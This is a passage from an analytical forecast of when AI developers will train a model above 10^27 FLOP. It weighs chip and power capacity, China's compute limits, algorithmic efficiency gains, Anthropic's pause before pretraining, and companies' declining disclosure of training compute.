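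Money is a larger consideration, though not a prohibitive one. The run would use about 700 million H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic effectively paid $1.50 to $2.50 an hour in 2024, and at those rates the run would cost $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion. Prices may have risen since then as demand for chips grew, but even at twice the highest rate the run would cost about $3.5 billion. That is roughly a third of the almost $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing and related infrastructure will cost for July to September 2026. Buying the hardware for the run would cost much more, about $10 billion, though the owner would still have the chips for years afterwards. That figure is a proportional share of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in August, when it had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents.

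### Competition for the same chips

The serious constraint on a 10^27 FLOP run is that a company has other uses for the hardware. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes AI's power demand as split about equally between training, experiments and inference. A chip used for one large run for three months can't serve customers or test research ideas in that time. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them, so the revenue a developer gives up by using chips for a large run is probably rising.

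The share of OpenAI's computing fleet needed for a 10^27 FLOP run fell quickly during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet, almost all of it owned by the company's cloud partners, was 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. A 90-day run of that size would have used 84% of it. A year later the fleet was about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), and the same run would have needed 18%. With a third of those chips, the run would take 50 days.

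Anthropic's position changed even more. At the end of 2024 it had about 209,000 H100-equivalents, too few to do the run in 90 days even if it used them all. By the end of 2025 it had between 1.1 and 1.3 million, depending on what share were Amazon's Trainium chips, and a third of them could do the run in about 72 days. It has since added the use of all 276,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 under a May 2026 agreement with SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. That site alone could do the run in about 105 days.

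These totals overstate what a company can use for a single training run, because its chips are spread across many sites and customers depend on some of them. Epoch AI also warns that the largest data centre isn't necessarily the largest training cluster, since an owner may divide a site among users or workloads. The argument from capacity still holds for a 10^27 FLOP run, which needs a fifth to two-fifths of a leading site, though it would be much weaker if the run needed a whole site.

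Several American developers have enough chips and power to do a run above 10^27 FLOP now if they put it ahead of other uses, but that doesn't show that they will. Their capacity has grown much faster than the size of the largest known training run, so they have probably been using most of their new compute for something other than a single larger run.

### What changes at 10^28 and 10^29

A run ten times larger would leave no margin. The table lists the requirements for 90-day runs, assuming 40% utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic, Blackwell chips and a rental price of $2 per H100-hour.

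| Requirement | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 0.32 million | 3.2 million | 32 million |
| IT power | 0.27 GW | 2.7 GW | 27 GW |
| Rental cost | $1.4 billion | $14 billion | $140 billion |

On these assumptions, no site today can do 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. Colossus 2 would need all its chips for about six and a half months, and Abilene would need more than nine, which is past the point where Epoch AI thinks a run stops making economic sense. Moving entirely to 8-bit arithmetic could halve those times if utilisation held up, but the run would still occupy the world's largest site for more than three months, and the site's users would have to serve their customers on other chips. Site size, run length and competition from inference for chips therefore all limit runs at this scale, though new sites should ease all three limits by 2028.

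Epoch AI estimates that a three-month training run larger than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP can't use its chips efficiently, because moving data begins to take longer than the arithmetic. Larger batches would raise that limit, since chips would exchange results less often. If batches can grow as fast as one published estimate suggests, efficiency wouldn't start to decline until about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

A run of 10^29 FLOP would hit nearly every limit at once. Completing it in 90 days would require more chips than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, nevertheless concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 MW. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become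 four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama's, or about 6 GW.

That study projected that power would run short first, followed by chip manufacturing. It estimated that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030, enough for 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and that a network of sites could draw 2 to 45 GW. Data could also limit training. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10^29 FLOP run would use about 580 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's low estimate of the text, images and video available by 2030, which was equivalent to 400 trillion tokens.

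Construction since then fits the lower part of the power range. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, but the largest site in Epoch AI's current projections, Fairwater Wisconsin, reaches only 2.26 GW in 2028. A 6 GW run would need a campus almost three times that size, or training across several campuses. Google already has clusters of neighbouring campuses around Omaha and Columbus, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter survey of the largest sites, describes training across campuses as a growing industry focus. Epoch AI says companies have so far demonstrated such training only below frontier scale.

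Financing has not stopped the build-out yet, but there are signs of strain. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Two months earlier, it had projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would make them more dependent on lenders and investors. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that also found continued growth feasible, lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy. A loss of investor confidence could delay the sites needed for a 10^29 FLOP run without affecting those that can already support a 10^27 FLOP run.

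### What developers are building for 2027

Developers have been far more specific about their data centres than about the training runs they plan to do there. The nearest thing to a public plan for a larger run is Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's figure of 400,000 GPUs for Astra's successor. If those are Blackwell chips and OpenAI used all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would deliver about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Huang sells the chips, so he has an interest in quoting large numbers. The cluster may also run experiments and serve customers, but a third of its output over those 90 days would be enough for a 10^27 FLOP run.

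For the first half of 2027, construction plans mostly enlarge existing sites. Epoch AI's August projection for Colossus 2 was 1,824,000 H100-equivalents by the end of February, and its June data had Fairwater Wisconsin growing to 890,000 that month. After that it expected no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of the year. Its next three record-holders are due between October 2027 and January 2028, and the first of them would be only about 10% larger than the enlarged Colossus 2:

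| Site | User | Projected date | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^28 FLOP using every chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 145 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | not named | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 83 |
| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 78 |

These dates may slip. Epoch AI thinks future sites are more likely to be late than early. For example, Lee wrote in December 2025 that Fairwater Wisconsin would be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or 10^27 FLOP in under a week. Epoch AI now projects that the site will be complete in the second quarter of 2028.

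Delays of that kind affect the date of the first 10^28 FLOP run, but a 10^27 FLOP run could use existing chips. A developer that began pretraining on 1 January 2027 could finish in early April, leaving nearly two months for post-training and release before the RAND question's deadline of 31 May.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that, if training runs kept growing at their usual rate, the largest would use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents two years later. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform nearly 8 × 10^27 FLOP, or almost eight times the 10^27 threshold.

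### China's position

Chinese developers face a much tighter limit. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI sites. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much computing power they could support. Coloured ghosting in the images showed that some of the fans were turning, so the buildings were probably in use. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips require, and three of those were operating.

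Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They put this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, though Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers the share to between 5% and 6%. At 40% utilisation, the whole campus would take about 357 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, well past the practical maximum for a training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 H100-equivalents once the fourth building opens in late December 2026, which would cut the time to nine months, and 141,000 in early 2028, which would cut it to under seven.

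Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. Epoch AI's June data put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100-equivalents, so either that estimate has come down or the gap between the top Chinese sites is wider than the later search suggests. Even a site that size would need more than seven months to reach 10^27 FLOP. The Chinese company Meituan claims that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China set out to check this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If each accelerator matched a 910C, that cluster would need about two years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

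China as a whole has enough chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, and a 90-day run would need a little under half of them. But they are spread across many sites and customers, and Horinger's share is only 11%. Someone would have to bring together chips from several sites or train across long distances.

Chinese production won't remove the shortage soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In its longer study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028, by which time Huawei's weaker chip designs will matter more. Chinese buyers already want more chips than Huawei can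 make, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

Chinese companies could fill the gap with American chips only by using them outside China. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed from competing in China's data center computing market", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, and the Chinese government has instructed technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. That made renting chips in a foreign data centre over the internet the obvious route to a very large run. Some foreign sites are big enough. Epoch AI projected in June that DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia would have 490,000 H100-equivalents by October, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in two months. Epoch AI does not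 name a user for the campus.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts that route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note that month from the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much it slows Chinese developers will depend on how many licences the US government grants and whether it can tell who is renting the chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says that export controls, immature Chinese hardware and a crackdown on copying from American models could together set Chinese developers back by up to nine months.

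Computing capacity elsewhere does little to make a non-US run more likely. The Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates could have 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028, but its listed user is OpenAI, and the RAND question is decided by the developer's nationality. A non-US run above the threshold is therefore most likely to come from China, where developers have very little time. A Chinese developer that started in the first week of December 2026 and trained without a break until 31 May 2027 would need about 164,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^27 FLOP, twice what Horinger has now. It would also have to publish the model on the day training finished.

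## The case that developers no longer need a run that large

In the United States, a chip shortage no longer explains why no publicly known training run exceeds 10^27 FLOP. Another possible explanation is that a larger run is no longer the cheapest way to get a better model. If better algorithms and more post-training give the same improvement with fewer operations, the largest run can stay roughly the same size while data centres keep growing.

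### The GPT-5 precedent

OpenAI's 2025 releases were the first good example supporting this argument. Each full generation of GPT models up to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and had probably begun as an attempt at GPT-5, used still more compute but disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5, released six months after GPT-4.5, outperformed it on many useful tasks with less training compute.

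Epoch AI attributes the reversal to more effective post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

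OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 or a larger model, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and the chips. Post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a big model, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and told Transformer that using about half of them on one run for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that large runs had become unnecessary. It was the best model OpenAI could finish by August 2025, and a larger one with the same post-training might have been better.

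The saving was also temporary. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1. Tripling post-training raises the total from 101 to 103, or 2%. Once post-training has grown to 100 units, tripling it raises the total from 200 to 400. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training in this example would catch up with pretraining in eight months. From then on, scaling up post-training would make the run substantially larger, because reinforcement learning counts towards the total. A model with 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and ten times as much reinforcement learning would have used 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

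In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that post-training couldn't keep growing at this pace for much more than a year, so it expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 did use more, whichever estimate for GPT-4.5 is correct. It is less clear whether growth has returned to the old trend, as Epoch AI also expected. Josh You expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, and none has been publicly reported so far.

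### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Better evidence for the argument came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 relayed the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

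A shortage of chips partly explains the size of GPT-5's training run, but it can't explain these small runs. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, and Anthropic had at least 1.1 million at the end of 2025. The company reached the frontier with less than five times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and didn't clearly beat them. Similarly, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and observers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to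 a result". But if a developer with weaker algorithms can use more compute to reach the frontier, it still has a reason to do a very large run.

McCandlish said only "most" and gave no figures for individual models, so some could be much larger. Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5 is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 13 times the level McCandlish named. Either Mythos 5 is one of the exceptions or Nesov's estimate is too high by more than a factor of ten. McCandlish's statement also covers only released models, and Anthropic has at least three unreleased ones, dated August, September and November 2026.

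McCandlish also did not explain whether Anthropic's totals include shared base models or the larger models used in distillation. If they don't, a small model that learned from a 10^27 FLOP teacher could truthfully be reported as using less than 10^26 FLOP. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this, but the statement doesn't rule it out. This would also matter to a regulator, since a model reported that way would fall below a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

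### How fast the methods are improving

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. If a model needed 10^26 FLOP last year and an equally capable one needs 2.5 × 10^25 today, efficiency has risen fourfold. Measuring this requires two equally capable models and a reliable compute figure for each, but developers rarely publish them for their newest models. The most recent public measurements therefore track pretraining loss or capability over time, both of which also improve when runs get larger.

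The most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

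More compute can hardly explain that change by itself. Suppose that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by about the same amount, and that the compute behind OpenAI's base models had been doubling once a year before 2026. For compute alone to make the loss fall 7.1 times as fast, it would have to double 7.1 times a year, or grow about 137-fold. The largest data centres have grown 3.3-fold a year. Better algorithms and better data probably explain much of the rest.

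The sevenfold change still does not show that the rate of efficiency gains rose sevenfold. OpenAI measured loss on code, so training on more or better code could lower it quickly without an equal gain elsewhere. The earlier trend was also unusually flat, partly because OpenAI was focusing on post-training. In figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, the loss changed little while capability rose. The right-hand column is AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses.

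| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four and scored 10 points above GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with no visible change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved at almost equal loss, though by less, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this happens because pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal to use loss as a limit on AI development.

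Some of the gain in o1 and o3 came from greater inference compute, which training totals leave out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to rise faster at about the time these models appeared. It can't cleanly separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from that of more inference compute, since developers adopted both within a few months. One of its four measures, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If so, post-training replaces pretraining better on the kinds of task that developers train for than on others, which leaves a reason to build larger base models.

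The latest evidence on overall pace comes from METR's review of internal data at Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That rate combines gains from larger runs and better methods, and outsiders can't separate the two because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

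The companies probably have the missing rates of efficiency gain but keep them private because publishing them would help competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who regards gains in compute efficiency as a very large component of the acceleration. The public evidence supports the direction of this claim but doesn't quantify it.

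### Where the compute goes instead

Anthropic's finances show that a final training run can be a small part of a developer's compute spending. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.6% of the total. Unless Anthropic was training a very large unreleased model, the final runs of its public models used a small part of its research compute.

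OpenAI's spending also supports this case. According to projections that Epoch AI takes from The Information, the company's spending on research compute, including final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 cost between $200 million and just under $500 million, or 4% to 10% of the 2024 figure. OpenAI also needs compute to serve customers, and Transformer cites an estimate that inference used 44% of the company's compute in 2025.

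In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for regular public disclosures, the research share covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of these. The paper's example disclosure assigns 64% of compute to this category, but the number is illustrative and doesn't describe a real company. Even a real disclosure in that format wouldn't reveal the size of the largest run, because it would group final runs with experiments.

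Anthropic has published actual, though narrow, figures on how it allocates compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the company wants the public to be able to follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that during 13–20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute and research done by AI systems used about 12%. Both are smaller as shares of the company's total compute. Neither figure separates experiments from final runs, and a large run could easily fall outside the week measured or peak during it.

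Experiments take so much compute partly because a mistake in a large run is expensive. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has described experiments as a way to make sure the algorithm is right before committing to a big run. Experiments are also getting larger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Better algorithms therefore reduce the compute needed for a given model but increase the compute needed for research.

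Budgets have grown faster than that. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. A developer whose budget grows at that rate can double the size of its most demanding experiments every year and still have more to spend on its largest run. The small Claude models therefore look like a choice about priorities, which Anthropic could change from one model to the next.

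### Restraint as a separate reason

A developer may also want a larger run but delay it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic did not yet meet the higher standard of alignment and security it had set for its next generation of models, and that it needed time to better protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News.

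One commenter on the post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was about to spend its compute on post-training them anyway. The charts that Kaplan published four days later give this some support. They include an unreleased model from November, which 机器之心 says has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. So Anthropic evidently had a new base model to work on. Its reasons for pausing could still be sincere, but it probably gave up less by pausing because the timing was convenient.

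The delay mostly affects when a run might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic announced no limit on the size of the run, and it can use the chips for other work in the meantime. A 90-day run that starts on 1 January would still leave time for a release before the RAND question's deadline. Another six weeks of delay would push the end of the run to mid-May and leave less than three weeks for post-training and release.

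Waiting may even make the eventual model more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying runs while research continues creates a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that developers can apply all at once in the next run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. That delay is short compared with the time between major models, so most of the overhang would remain.

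### Why efficient developers may still scale up

Lifland's worry assumes that better algorithms and larger runs reinforce each other, and so does the main reply to the efficiency argument. The relationship is usually written as

E = A × C

Effective compute (E) is the amount of compute an earlier method would have needed for the same result. It equals training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to that method (A). If A = 10, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, and a run of 10^27 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^28. A tenfold larger run still provides ten times the effective compute when the algorithm is better, so a developer that stays at 10^26 FLOP can lose its lead to a competitor with equally good methods and a larger run.

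The formula doesn't settle how large a run a developer should choose, because research and training compete for the same budget. A simple model gives some idea. Let a developer divide a compute budget B between research, R, and one final run, C, and suppose that efficiency grows as R^r, where r measures how well research pays. The developer gets the most effective compute by maximising R^r × C, which gives

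C = B / (1 + r)

If r is 3, the final run should take a quarter of the budget, and if r is 9 it should take a tenth. More productive research lowers the final run's share, but for any fixed r the best run still grows in proportion to the budget. On these assumptions, a developer whose budget quadruples every year should also quadruple the size of its largest run every year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, that run would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 20 months. That is too late for the RAND deadline if Anthropic's largest model is that small, though the exceptions McCandlish allowed for could be much closer to 10^27.

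The model leaves out the cost of serving customers. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run with ten times the compute produces an AI model with about 3.2 times as many parameters, and each token costs 3.2 times as much to serve. This gives a company short of inference chips a strong reason to keep its models small, but a weaker reason to keep its training runs small, because it could train a small model on many more tokens or train a large one and distil it. Because distillation is possible, Epoch AI doubts that serving costs explain much of the choice of training run size for GPT-5.

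Astra is the best available test of whether efficiency has removed the need for scale. By 2026 OpenAI knew how to get large gains from post-training, and its pretraining loss was falling faster than ever. It could have repeated GPT-5 and released another model smaller than GPT-4.5. Instead, it trained its largest model so far, on chips equal to about 14% of its whole fleet at the end of 2025. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would have used less than 3% of Anthropic's fleet at that time.

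OpenAI's choice fits the view that the gains from efficiency and scale multiply each other, but it doesn't show how much scale contributed. Nobody outside the company knows how well Astra would have performed with a tenth of the compute, and Anthropic's results suggest it might have done well. Developers could also shift compute away from large runs for another year if they find a new technique that needs as little compute as reasoning did in 2024.

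However, the record will stay below 10^27 FLOP only if every developer with enough chips makes Anthropic's choice, and OpenAI trains Astra's successor with barely more compute than it used for Astra.

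## The case that the crossing may never be announced

If Astra's successor, or a model from Anthropic or Google, uses more than 10^27 FLOP, none of the main American or European AI laws would require the developer to tell the public. The leading companies now usually don't disclose the total, and Our World in Data notes that many of the newest leading models already have no compute figure. A crossing could therefore happen in 2027, or could already have happened, and no one outside the company would be able to say which model it was.

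An unannounced crossing would not show up on the usual charts. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the group's chart tool displays only models with a training compute estimate. If a run used 2 × 10^27 FLOP but had no estimate, Astra would stay at the top.

### From published totals to system cards

In 2020 the total was an ordinary part of a research paper. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta kept up this level of detail for longer than most of its rivals. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 405B gave 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which any reader could check:

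6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

OpenAI had stopped disclosing training compute by 2023, when its report on GPT-4 withheld both that figure and the model's architecture. Since then, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the company has documented its models in a scattered mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. A system card is mainly a safety document, covering tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards the developer added. OpenAI's launch post for Astra reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The public learned the scale of Astra's training from executives' remarks about chips.

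Other companies also disclosed less in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents late, which drew the attention of British lawmakers.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of them about compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The companies whose models probably used the most compute were the least open about it. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their final run, and neither trains models anywhere near the largest.

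The fall in the average exaggerates the change, because the index also adopted new indicators that year. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a total of 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP for the 2024 edition and gave no total in 2025, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute even when its developer scores poorly on transparency. xAI, assessed on Grok 3, tied for last place with 14 points in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), yet Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 3 is unusually precise.

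Developers of open models also often publish enough information to estimate a training run's compute without publishing the total. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 pretraining disclosures, all for models whose weights anyone can download. Only two met its criterion for reporting the final run's compute, but 37 met its criterion for reporting data size. The weights reveal the number of parameters, so an outsider who also knows the number of training tokens can estimate the compute. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes the same point about dataset size, but cautions that it does not account for the many versions a developer trained and never released.

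*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. It found compute figures for all 35 open-weight systems but only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and for none of the closed models from 2026. Costa picked the systems, so these shares don't describe the whole industry, and an estimate for the closed model Astra appeared soon afterwards. Still, the developers with enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP run mostly keep their best models closed.

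### Why companies keep quiet, and why some talk

OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave two reasons for withholding details, competition and safety. The competitive reason is easier to see. A rival learns little from a model's total training compute alone, but can compare it with the model's test scores to judge how efficient the developer's methods are. For example, if Anthropic disclosed a smaller total for Claude than a rival had assumed, the rival would know to look for better algorithms.

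Sam McCandlish wrote on 4 December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that sharing this information would hurt Anthropic competitively, but that regulation had become too important an issue for continued secrecy. Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

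The disclosure therefore supported a policy argument and also signaled to customers and investors that Anthropic gets more from its chips than its rivals do. But a limit that covers only "most" models may not apply to the largest, the only one that matters for a crossing.

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on the same day, but his reason was different. OpenAI had published its own the month before. "Labs rarely share this kind of data," he wrote, and he said he was "responding in kind". If one company announced the total training compute of a frontier model, others might follow, but no company has done so yet.

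Companies disclose figures about hardware much more freely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says a lot is known about xAI's Colossus data centres, and that OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its own, which Epoch AI used to work out the size of the company's fleet. Estimates for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta involve more guesswork. xAI started years after its rivals, and a huge cluster was probably the best available proof that it could catch up. Such figures impress investors and reveal little about training methods.

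The main reason to doubt that a crossing would stay hidden is that Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang like to talk about numbers of chips, and a chip count plus a rough schedule is enough for an estimate. But a developer can boast about a data centre without saying how long any one training run lasted. A very large total is also less impressive now that a competitor has reached the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP.

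### How far an outside estimate can miss

Nesov's estimates for Anthropic's models show how much a single sentence from a developer can change. The earlier figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP was probably for Mythos 5. The day after McCandlish's post, Nesov used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread on what the post meant for governance.

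The two numbers are not directly comparable, so the fourfold difference between them is not necessarily a correction. They may concern different base models. Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together in June 2026, and Nesov writes "Mythos/Fable" as if they were a pair, without saying outright that they share a base model. The first number also assumes 8-bit arithmetic and the second 16-bit. The second is a supposition as well, since Nesov wrote "*if* Fable 5.0 needed" that much in order to work out what a cheaper copy would take.

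If the two models do share a base, the change would mean assuming both fewer chips and a different number format. By the hardware formula, at 40% utilisation over 90 days, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic takes about 209,000 H100s, while 3 × 10^26 in 16-bit takes about 96,000. Roughly half of the fourfold gap (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the smaller number of chips, and the other half from the switch to 16-bit arithmetic, which each chip performs at about half the rate. Nobody outside Anthropic can check either assumption.

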